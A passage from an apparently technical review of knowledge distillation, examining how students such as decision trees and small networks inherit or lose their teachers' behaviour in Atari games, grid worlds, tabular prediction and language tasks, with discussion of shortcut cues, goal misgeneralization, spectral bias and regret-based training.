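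That branch matters in LazyEnemy, a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The game's source code is not public, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, change its memory while it runs. Whenever the ball is moving towards the player, they overwrite the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent's height then no longer shows where the ball is, only roughly where it was when the opponent hit it.

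The tree program played worse in this version. Kohler and colleagues then replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that single test, without retraining. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer did worse against the lazy opponent. This is good evidence that the test caused the drop, but it doesn't show how the test got into the program.

### Trees that compare two features

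An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, but a Pong player needs to know whether the ball is above the paddle, which depends on two heights. Kohler and colleagues therefore let their trees also test the difference between any two features.

Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any height from 0 to 1, and the teacher moves up whenever the ball is higher. On a plot with one height on each axis, the teacher's boundary is a diagonal line. A single test on the difference between the two heights reproduces this line exactly. A tree that tests only one height at a time can draw only horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase of $k$ equal steps takes $2k$ leaves and gives the wrong action in $1/(4k)$ of positions. With 16 steps, the tree has 32 leaves and is wrong in about 1.6 percent of positions.

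A staircase with 32 leaves uses up a 64-node tree, leaving no nodes to work out the ball's direction. Finding the direction also requires comparing the ball's present and previous positions, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time would need another staircase inside each branch of the first. This is consistent with the 769 nodes that Bastani and colleagues' tree needed for a perfect score in their own version of Pong.

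On the Atari games, no single-feature tree that Kohler and colleagues tried came close to its teacher, even with many nodes. 64-node trees with two-feature tests matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games, though not on Tennis. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes single-feature tests as a useful inductive bias for tables where each column relates to the answer independently, but in Pong the two heights matter mainly in relation to each other.

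Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) make a more controlled comparison in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained small networks on lists of objects and ready-made relations between them, such as distances and speeds, then distilled the networks into trees. Removing the relations made a significant difference to the networks in only one of nine games, but it made the trees worse in six. Unlike a network, a tree that tests one feature at a time cannot calculate the difference between two inputs. The student's architecture clearly causes a loss of capability here.

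### Whether the student inherited the flaw

Neural policies for Pong rely on the opponent even before they are distilled. Delfosse and colleagues found that one of their distilled trees chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary neural agents, trained on screen images without distillation, in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the neural agents and the trees fell to the level of random play. Performance dropped similarly for agents trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

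Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the ball's flickering on the screen makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue than the ball. However, agents played about as well without that cue, averaging 17.5 points in ordinary Pong when their inputs left out the opponent and 17.2 when their inputs included it.

An earlier paper, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), compared two hand-written opponents. One always followed the ball, and the other moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. Neural agents trained against the first opponent learned to win more often, and the paper suggests that they used its paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a collection of modified Atari games, also reports that agents trained on Pong rely heavily on the opponent's position.

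The neural teacher in Kohler and colleagues' experiment may well have tracked the opponent too, in which case the tree copied it correctly. They do not show that the teacher kept playing well against the lazy opponent, which they would need to do to attribute the failure to the student. The Pong result is therefore weak evidence that distillation changed anything.

The policy also probably doesn't have the wrong goal, although Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment. An agent that falls to random play when the opponent disappears isn't competently pursuing a different goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the agent acts on a shortcut reward function, from reliance on a shortcut policy. The Pong agents look more like they rely on a shortcut policy, since they still seem to be trying to return the ball but use poor evidence of where it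 is.

Kohler and colleagues' second edit corrects a clearer case of a wrong goal. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and, according to the game's manual, should rescue divers. The agents' reward came from killing enemies, and neither the neural teacher nor the distilled tree brought the divers it had collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added a two-line rule at the top of a 32-node program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver. This raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. But the student had not diverged from its teacher, because both were pursuing the reward the developers had actually specified.

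There is also little sign that trees are more fragile than networks in modified games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 15 games with one change each, mostly intended to make the game easier. Human players improved on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural agents trained on screen images, lost more than half its performance on 10 games, while the distilled trees of Delfosse and colleagues lost less than 30 percent on 9. But the trees had the advantage of receiving object positions, so colour changes hardly affected them.

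### An aligned teacher and a misleading cue

The Pong experiments lack a teacher that is known to follow the ball, so this example uses a hypothetical one. The distillation set contains 10,000 states from games against the ordinary opponent. The rules "move towards the ball's height" and "move towards the opponent's height" choose the same action in all but 10 of them, so a student that learns the opponent rule has a fidelity of 99.9 percent. If the two rules disagree in half of all states against a lazy opponent, the student's fidelity there is 50 percent, the same as it would get by choosing up or down at random.

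More data of the same kind would not change the proportions. DAgger, which adds states that the student reaches, might not help either, because the correlation comes from how the opponent moves, regardless of what controls the other paddle.

The rule the student learns depends on its biases and on how well it can observe each cue. A decision tree splits on the test that reduces error most. With perfect measurements, the ball rule makes no errors and the opponent rule makes 10, so the tree should split on the ball. If flicker corrupts the student's measurements of the ball in 20 states, but not the teacher's because it uses several frames at once, the ball rule makes up to 20 errors and the tree may split on the opponent instead. If the measurements are perfect but the training sample lacks the 10 states where the rules disagree, the two rules tie, and the result depends on how the software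 breaks ties.

A network trained by gradient descent tends to use both cues. Let $b$ and $o$ be the moves that the ball rule and the opponent rule recommend, each $+1$ for up or $-1$ for down, with up and down equally common. The teacher's action is always $b$. Let the student's output be $w_b b + w_o o$, with both weights starting at zero and a squared loss. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $b$ and $o$, then

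$$\frac{d(w_b+w_o)}{dt}=(1+\rho)\,(1-w_b-w_o),\qquad \frac{d(w_b-w_o)}{dt}=(1-\rho)\,(1-w_b+w_o)$$

With 10 disagreements in 10,000, $\rho$ is 0.998. The sum of the weights approaches 1 at a rate of 1.998, and their difference does so at a rate of 0.002, about a thousand times more slowly. Early in training, both weights are close to 0.5. The student already reproduces the teacher's usual moves, but its output is near zero where the two rules disagree. It will eventually learn to ignore the opponent, but this takes far more training than reaching high fidelity.

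The student relies more on a cue that gives it a stronger signal. The opponent's paddle is larger than the ball, so it may produce a stronger signal in an image network. When two cues are nearly identical, gradient descent early in training gives each one influence over the student's output in proportion to the square of its signal strength. If the opponent's signal is three times as strong as the ball's, it gets about nine tenths of the influence, and the student follows the opponent wherever the two rules disagree.

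Other choices in distillation make the student more likely to track the ball. If the teacher's probabilities vary smoothly with the ball's height, a student that tracks the opponent will fit the soft labels slightly wrong in many states where the opponent lags a little behind the ball, not only in the 10 where the chosen action differs. Weighting states by how much a mistake would lower the score, as VIPER does, could also help. If each of the 10 states counts 100 times as much as any other, they make up about 9 percent of the weighted data. This weighting only helps if choosing the wrong action in those states would lower the score in the training game. In Kohler and colleagues' Atari Pong experiments, it made little difference to the trees' average scores.

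Kohler and colleagues also report a real case where the teacher's rule is fully known. They distilled a human expert's policy for fertilizing maize in a crop simulator. The expert applies fixed amounts of 27, 35 and 54 units, depending only on the number of days since planting. The distilled program matched the expert's actions 100 percent of the time, yet some of its tests use grain weight and biomass. The test that separates 35 units from 54 compares the nitrogen level with biomass. In an ordinary season, biomass rises with the number of days, so using biomass in place of the number of days makes no difference. If a crop grew unusually slowly, the program could apply 35 units on the day when the expert would apply 54.

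Nothing in the training data required the program to use biomass instead of days, so the choice came from the tree-learning algorithm's inductive bias. Kohler and colleagues did not test the program in unusual seasons, and they present its use of these features as agronomically sensible. But the program is a better example than Pong of a student whose rule differs from a sound teacher's.

### The same failure without a teacher

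Such a failure might also occur in a policy trained without a teacher, so distillation may not be the cause. Marton and colleagues provide a control in DistShift, a small grid world in which an agent must walk around lava to reach a goal. They trained a tree directly by reinforcement learning, with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The tree solved this task consistently.

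The tree's tests showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to go around lava or look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. They report that neural policies behaved the same way. When they retrained the tree on random layouts, it learned to recognize the goal and walk to it, and it solved the new layouts.

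The single training layout is enough to explain the failure. Neither distillation nor the tree architecture is needed, because the tree had no teacher and the neural policies were not trees. Measuring a student's fidelity on that layout would not have exposed the problem. Trees distilled from a neural teacher scored 0.952 and 0.954 there, against the teacher's 0.951. The evidence for the repair is a set of example layouts without success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the retrained tree is. Marton and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, although an agent that gets stuck shows less competence than the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level.

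### Which cue becomes the goal

When several features mark the goal equally well, some are more likely than others to determine what the agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in 108 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

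The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never faced such choices in training. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the standard type of network for images. This may not hold in general, since the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, putting colour ahead of shape.

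Brown and Young also built a model of how these preferences form. Let $\phi$ list the features of the training goal and $\phi'$ those of another object, and let the matrix $S$ describe how strongly the network picks up each feature. In the simplest case, training on the goal gives the other object a value proportional to

$$\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}$$

For example, suppose the training goal is a red cross and the network picks up shape twice as strongly as colour. Each feature contributes to the learned value in proportion to the square of its signal strength, so shape counts for 4 and colour for 1. The agent therefore values a blue cross at $4/5$ of the red cross and a red ring at $1/5$, and prefers the blue cross. As in the Pong example, the strengths are squared because gradient descent changes the weights of strong signals faster and those signals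 also contribute more to the output.

Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even one that did not share them. If the two goals had one feature in common, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. A student that had other training before distillation may likewise favour a cue it learned to use then. Brown and Young used one network design and one training run per sequence, and none of their agents learned from a teacher, so the size of the effect in distillation is unknown.

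### Training where the agent does worst

Varied layouts repaired the DistShift tree, but someone had to think of moving the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for informative levels automatically. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward, which failures on rare levels hardly affect. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable maximum regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the revealing levels were at first.

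The algorithm stores levels on which it estimates that regret is high. It trains the agent on these levels and regularly tests new ones as possible replacements. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to produce similar ones.

They compared regret-based training with ordinary training in three maze games in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In one game, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse made this mistake until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. With all the regret-based methods, it learned to find the cheese when that share was only 1 percent. In the second game, a dish usually marks the cheese's position, and ordinary training worked once the cheese was away from the dish in about 1 percent of levels. The strongest regret-based method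 edited levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. With it, the mouse learned the right goal in all three games at every nonzero share of such exceptions they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Researchers can seldom calculate the best score exactly in real tasks. In the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results. An aligned teacher might help, since its score on a level could be compared with the student's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use teachers, so this is untested.

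The search is also limited to the levels that the algorithm can produce. An algorithm that could vary how the Pong opponent moves should find that a student following the opponent does badly against a lazy one. Replaying games against the ordinary opponent would never reveal this failure.

### Ensembles and more varied data

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tried two changes to distillation itself. They distilled a teacher into several students with different starting weights and averaged their outputs, and they varied the states in the distillation set. Their theory covers a teacher that is optimal in its training situations and students that are very wide networks. Under further smoothness assumptions, the gap between the best possible reward $J^*$ and the averaged students' reward $J$ satisfies,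 with high probability,

$$J^*-J\le C\left(\kappa A+\frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of students and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants for a given teacher, network and dataset. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how far the test situations can be from the nearest training situation.

They tested this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. In training, the arm's shoulder was at one of two, four or eight evenly spaced positions on a circle around the target, and in testing it could be anywhere on the circle. For rotations like these, $\kappa=2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest possible angle between a test position and its nearest training position. With four training positions, $\alpha$ is 45 degrees and $\kappa$ is 0.77.

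| Training positions | $\kappa$ | Students averaged | Reward at new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |

All these students earned 1.16 or 1.17 at the training positions, so their results there did not show how they differed at other positions. Increasing the number of training positions from four to eight helped more than averaging 100 students.

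A larger $N$ shrinks only the second term of the formula, which comes from differences between students with different starting weights. If every student relies on the same misleading cue because they share an architecture and a distillation set, their average will rely on it too. In the Pong example, averaging could help if some students followed the ball and others the opponent, but not if nearly all followed the opponent.

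Weltevrede and colleagues also showed that more varied data can help even when it adds no new training situations. In a harder version of the arm task, where the arm's starting pose also varied, they added runs from random poses at the same four shoulder positions. This raised the reward in new situations from 0.39 to 0.49, still far below the 1.14 that these students received in training.

In a second task, an agent navigated a grid of four rooms. The neural teacher averaged 0.92 on its training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues started the teacher from places that a separate exploring agent had reached, and distilled its actions from there into ten students. The average of the ten students did significantly better than the teacher on new layouts. Collecting the extra data took about 12 percent as many steps as training the teacher.

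The students' performance depended on the source of the actions as well as the variety of the states. Weltevrede and colleagues made another dataset by mixing the teacher's runs with runs by the exploring agent. Students trained on it did well when the teacher supplied the target action for every state. They did considerably worse when they copied the recorded actions, because half of their examples came from an agent that was not trying to reach the goal.

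## Tabular predictors copied between trees and neural networks

Banks and hospitals make many predictions from tables in which each row is a customer or patient and each column is a feature such as age or income. The usual models are neural networks and boosted trees. A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Developers sometimes train one kind of model to copy the other. Trees and networks extrapolate differently beyond the training data. Within its range, networks tend to produce smooth functions, while trees produce steps.

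### Spectral bias

A function of one input can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, where a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over a given range. The low-frequency waves make up the function's broad trend and the high-frequency ones its sharp changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that deep networks learn the low frequencies first, and that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface within the space of possible inputs.

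The reason is clearest for a very wide network trained with squared loss. Let $f_t$ be its outputs on the training inputs at time $t$, and $y$ the labels. Then

$$\frac{d(f_t-y)}{dt}=-K(f_t-y),\qquad f_t-y=\sum_i \alpha_i\,e^{-\mu_i t}\,\phi_i$$

where the matrix $K$ records how much training on one input changes the output on another. Its eigenvectors $\phi_i$ are patterns of error that shrink without changing shape, and the eigenvalue $\mu_i$ is the rate at which each one shrinks. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias in similar terms, as faster decay of the low-frequency patterns.

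Low frequencies have larger eigenvalues because training on one input also moves the outputs for its neighbours in the same direction. These changes add up when the error varies slowly, since neighbouring inputs need the same correction, but largely cancel when it varies rapidly and neighbours need opposite corrections. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time needed to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long.

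A square wave, which jumps back and forth between $-1$ and 1, shows what a student loses if it learns only the low frequencies:

$$\mathrm{sq}(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\cdots\right)$$

The term with frequency $k$ accounts for $8/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the first term accounts for 81 percent and the first three together account for 93 percent. A student that has learned only those three terms copies the teacher well on average, but 79 percent of its squared error falls in the tenth of inputs closest to a jump.

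The jumps are also where a decision based on the output would change. With a threshold of 0, this student still makes every decision correctly, because its output crosses 0 exactly at the jumps. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes the wrong decision on about 4 percent of inputs, all next to a jump.

Spectral bias also occurs in full-sized image classifiers, as Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after softening the labels by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of images. The networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. Larger networks learned high frequencies more readily. The more accurate networks changed more sharply between classes and more smoothly within them,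 so spectral bias does not prevent a network from learning a sharp boundary where the data require one.

### Irregular functions in tables

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) connected this bias to neural networks' weaker performance on tabular data. They compared trees and networks on 45 datasets, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows, and tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset. Tree-based models did better no matter how many settings the researchers tried.

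To find out why, they smoothed the training labels by averaging each one with those of similar rows, then tested the models on the original task. Light smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. This suggests that the true functions had jumps or rapid local changes, which the trees had learned and the networks had not.

Columns that were almost useless for prediction also contributed to the gap between ordinary networks and boosted trees. The tables had many such columns, and removing up to half of them barely affected the trees. Adding random columns widened the gap, and removing useless ones narrowed it.

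Grinsztajn and colleagues then rotated the data, replacing columns such as age and weight with random mixtures of all the columns. This put the networks ahead of the trees, reversing the earlier ranking. Once the columns are mixed, trees no longer benefit from testing one column at a time, while an ordinary network learns equally well from either version. However, a learner that is unaffected by rotation needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

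Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that a network's smoothness depends heavily on its activation function. For each of 16 datasets from Grinsztajn and colleagues, they searched for a suitable activation function, which could take any shape formed by about 50 connected line segments. The new functions closed the gap between simple networks and boosted trees. The best version first applied a separate learned function to each column, which produced sharp boundaries aligned with the columns, much like a tree's. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ordinary ReLU networks did well on some of them.

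The other change came from tabular foundation models, transformers pretrained on a large collection of mostly artificial tables. Such a model receives a whole labelled table as context and predicts new rows without further training. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with boosted trees on 153 datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best foundation model, TabICLv2, averaged 0.908, and the best boosted-tree model, CatBoost, averaged 0.876. The boosted trees used fixed settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap, but the 2022 finding that trees generally do better on such tables no longer holds.

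### Smooth students and stepped students

Suppose a boosted-tree model monitors a machine and outputs 1, an alarm, during one half-hour of the day and 0 the rest of the time. A developer trains a network to copy it, and the network has so far learned only frequencies of up to five cycles a day. The network's output in the middle of the half-hour is 0.23, so with a threshold of 0.5 it never raises the alarm. Its fidelity is still 98 percent, because its thresholded output matches the teacher's for the other 23 and a half hours.

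The network cannot reach 0.5 until it has learned frequencies of up to 12 cycles a day. Under the $k^2$ rule, a frequency of 12 cycles a day takes about 144 times as long to learn as one cycle a day. A developer who stops training when average fidelity looks high would therefore get a network that hasn't learned the exception. Sampling more inputs near the half-hour should help, because earlier work cited by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues shows that networks learn faster where the training data are denser.

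A similar loss occurs when a student network is much smaller than its teacher. In *Detail Consistent Stage-Wise Distillation for Efficient 3D MRI Segmentation*, Fan, Geng and colleagues (2026) copied a network that outlines brain tumours into one with a sixteenth of its parameters. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines out of 100. After ordinary distillation, the student scored 86.9 on the broad abnormal zone around the tumour, close to the teacher's 90.2. On the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, it scored 58.0, against the teacher's 76.2.

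Fan and colleagues then trained the student to match the fine detail in the teacher's internal signals, leaving out the coarse part and the noisiest detail. This raised the student's average score from 65.3 to 68.5, still below the teacher's 75.2. They attribute the lost detail to spectral bias and to the way these networks repeatedly shrink the image, but did not separate the two effects. The teacher and student had the same basic design, so the loss comes from the student's smaller size rather than a different architecture.

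Copying a neural network into a tree causes different errors. If the network's risk estimate rises smoothly with blood pressure, the tree replaces the curve with steps. Two patients with almost the same blood pressure can then get noticeably different estimates because they fall on either side of a threshold. More leaves make the steps smaller, but they also make the tree fit any noise in the teacher's labels.

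For example, suppose the teacher's output should rise evenly from 0 to 1 over $N$ training rows, but each label also contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A tree with $n$ leaves of equal width has an average squared error of about

$$\frac{1}{12n^2}+\frac{\sigma^2 n}{N}$$

The first term comes from the steps and the second from noise, which averages out less when each leaf holds fewer rows. With 1,000 rows and $\sigma=0.1$, a tree with 25 leaves has a typical error of 0.02. A tree with one leaf per row fits its noisy labels perfectly but has a typical error of 0.1. Spectral bias gives a network some protection from the noise, because the network tends to fit the smooth trend first.

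### Distilling tabular foundation models

Foundation models are slow to run because they process the whole labelled table for each batch of predictions. In Tanna and colleagues' tests on 153 datasets, TabICLv2 took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while a boosted-tree copy made with XGBoost took 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

If the row the teacher is labeling is also in its context, the teacher can look up the answer, and it gives the correct class a probability above 99.9 percent. The soft labels then give the student no more information than the original labels. To avoid this, Tanna and colleagues divide the training rows into five parts and label each part with a teacher that has only the other four as context.

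With labels from TabICLv2, the XGBoost student averaged an AUC of 0.882. Tanna and colleagues report that it kept 96.5 percent of the best teacher's AUC, but this percentage makes the student look better than it is because random guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary XGBoost model with no teacher averaged 0.872, so distillation closed a little over a quarter of the gap to TabICLv2's 0.908. The benefit was concentrated in tables with at most 21 columns. On one table with 1,558 columns, TabICLv2 scored slightly below CatBoost, at 0.972 against 0.978, and its student scored 0.950. Each result comes from a single training run, so the scores for individual datasets are uncertain.

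Noise in the labels does not seem to have harmed the tree students much. If it had, averaging the labels of several teachers should have helped, but the best combination raised the XGBoost student's AUC by only 0.0006. This is not conclusive, because the teachers may share errors that averaging cannot remove.

The same group studied medical data in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026). They measured calibration as well as accuracy because doctors act on predicted risks, and about 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent should have the condition. The table shows results for one teacher, TabPFNv2.6, and its students. LightGBM is another boosted-tree program. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the last column measures how much error rates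 differ between demographic groups.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Group gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, TabPFNv2.6 | 0.870 | 0.053 | 0.144 |
| LightGBM without a teacher | 0.853 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| LightGBM student | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.125 |
| Neural network student | 0.782 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

The tree student closed about half the accuracy gap and came close to the teacher's calibration. The network student did worse than the tree on every measure. Rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature reduced its calibration error to 0.074 but would not improve the AUC, because rescaling cannot change how the model ranks patients.

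The training method was at least partly responsible for these results, so the network's architecture doesn't fully explain them. On five datasets, Tanna and colleagues also trained the network on the correct labels alone, and its average AUC rose to 0.863, from 0.829 with the teacher's soft labels. Networks also sometimes collapsed to near-random predictions on tables with fewer than 750 rows and at most eight columns.

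In the medical study, a tree student had the largest drop in performance from its teacher. On a kidney disease dataset with 400 rows and three classes, the teacher TabPFNv2.5 had an AUC of 0.985, while its LightGBM student had only 0.749. Tanna and colleagues attribute the gap to how they set up LightGBM, so it may not reflect a tree's difficulty in copying a smooth teacher. They had LightGBM predict the soft labels by regression, which broke down with three or more classes, and they say the proper fix is a multiclass loss.

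*GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distilled TabICL into both LightGBM and XGBoost, using the same real rows, on tasks with more than two classes. The distilled LightGBM's AUC was 0.0869 lower than that of LightGBM trained without a teacher, while the distilled XGBoost's AUC was 0.0040 higher than that of XGBoost trained without one. Both students are boosted trees, whose predictions are step functions, so a general bias of trees cannot explain such a large difference.

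The students' losses on familiar data are capability failures, and none of these studies establishes how the students behave outside the training distribution. *Pocket Foundation Models* lists distribution shift as untested, and the medical study includes a warning against generalizing its fairness results to other groups of patients. Qin and colleagues' main experiments use the ordinary test rows of standard benchmarks. This work therefore gives a hospital no evidence about whether a student trained on one population would still follow its teacher when used on another.

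### How a teacher can offset the student's bias

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Strong Model?* that a strong teacher can help a student learn components that it would miss if it trained on raw data. If so, spectral bias does not always make a smooth student smooth out a strong teacher.

They analyse linear regression, in which the teacher and student each combine a fixed set of features. The target is a sum of components, and a model learns a component faster if its features express that component strongly. In the model's features, the strength of component $k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that the later, finer components fade more quickly. After $N$ training examples, the model has learned roughly the first

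$$k^*\propto N^{1/\alpha}$$

components. A strong teacher has a smaller $\alpha$ than its student.

For instance, suppose $\alpha$ is 2 for the teacher and 4 for the student, and both train on 10,000 raw examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the teacher learns 100 components and the student learns 10. If the student trains on the teacher's outputs instead, it can eventually learn the same 100. When the target's weights are similar in size across components, this reduces the student's excess error (the part that better training could remove) from about 0.1 to about 0.01.

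The student gains because the teacher can label any number of new inputs, and its labels don't contain the random noise found in raw labels. The student's bias still makes the fine components slow to learn. By the same formula, a student with $\alpha=4$ needs on the order of $100^4$ (100 million) examples to learn 100 components with a fixed step size. It could also learn them from 100 million raw examples, but raw labels are usually much scarcer than teacher labels.

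Wu and colleagues' simulations fit this account. A student trained on 500,000 examples labelled by a teacher did about as well as the teacher, and better than a student trained on 2,000 raw examples. Wu and colleagues also distilled a large image network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its students improved in every case, and those whose features faded fastest relative to the teacher's improved most. The students trained only a final linear layer on fixed features, so the experiment follows the theory closely but is very different from ordinary distillation.

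If a student can represent part of the target that its teacher cannot, it won't learn that part from the teacher's outputs, however many examples it gets. But when the teacher is weak and noisy, the student's bias can be useful. The student learns the minor components slowly, so training can be stopped before it has copied much of the noise in them.

Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra teacher labels also help on real tables. Their method first trains the student on artificial rows labelled by the teacher, then continues training on the real rows. On two-class tasks, this raised the AUC of network students by 1.76 to 2.19 points over distillation on real rows alone. Training the network on the correct labels first did not work as well, so the benefit does not come only from longer training.

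With the extra rows, network students did about as well as tree students. On two-class tasks, the network students beat CatBoost by 0.87 points on average, compared with 0.74 for LightGBM students and 0.84 for XGBoost students. So the network architecture does not inevitably produce the large deficit that Tanna and colleagues found in network students.

The benefit of artificial rows has a limit. Qin and colleagues derive a condition under which training on them is sure to beat distillation on real rows alone, and it includes a penalty of the form

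$$B\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2C}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of artificial rows, $B$ and $C$ are constants, and $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ measures how much the artificial inputs differ from the real ones. More rows reduce only the second term. In the experiments, going from one to ten artificial rows per real row raised the AUC on two-class tasks by 0.98 points in the first stage of training, but going from ten to forty added only 0.29.

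On present evidence, the student's bias does not always determine what it learns. A student that can represent the teacher's function can learn its finer details if it gets enough labelled inputs in the right places. Wu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover decision trees, which have no fixed features and do not learn by gradient descent. It also assumes that the student's training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so, like Li and He's bound, it gives no guarantee outside that distribution.

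## Copying across network designs: convolution, recurrence and attention

A teacher can pass on some of its inductive biases even to a student with a different design. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) make the strongest case for this in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*. They chose tasks on which one kind of neural network generalizes better than another, then distilled the better network into the worse one and measured how much the gap in generalization shrank.

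### Recurrent teachers and Transformer students

One of the teachers was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It reads one word at a time and stores all its information about earlier words in a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, which it updates with the same function at each step. The student was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to access every word in its input directly.

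The LSTM and the Transformer both had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must be plural although the nearest noun is singular, so the network has to follow the structure of the sentence. Without a teacher, the LSTM was correct on 97.7 percent of test sentences and the Transformer on 95.4 percent. The Transformer did better on the training sentences, with 99.6 percent correct against 98.6, so it could fit the data but generalized less well.

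The table also includes two Transformers with some of the LSTM's features. In one, each word has access only to earlier words. The other has the same restriction and also applies a single layer repeatedly.

| Student | No teacher | Teacher of the student's own design | LSTM teacher | Share of the gap to the LSTM closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 24% |
| Transformer, earlier words only | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 62% |
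| The same, with a repeated layer | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 73% |

For the ordinary Transformer, the LSTM teacher closed about a quarter of the gap, leaving 1.7 percentage points. Teachers with the same design as the student made little difference, so most of the gain came from the LSTM rather than from soft labels in general. The LSTM closed a larger share of the gap for students that already resembled it.

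Abnar and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models that predicted every next word. They grouped sentences by the number of misleading nouns and averaged verb accuracy across the groups. The Transformer scored 0.919 when trained alone and 0.932 after learning from a small LSTM. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, rose from 57.5 to 59.1. The student was slightly worse at predicting words in general but better at verb agreement, which suggests that the LSTM passed on a specific bias.

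### Convolutional teachers and fully connected students

The test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences, so an experiment with images gives better evidence about inputs outside the distillation set. The teacher was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can recognize a pattern wherever it appears. The student was a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel. Abnar and colleagues trained all the networks on ordinary MNIST digits, then tested them on rescaled or shifted digits.

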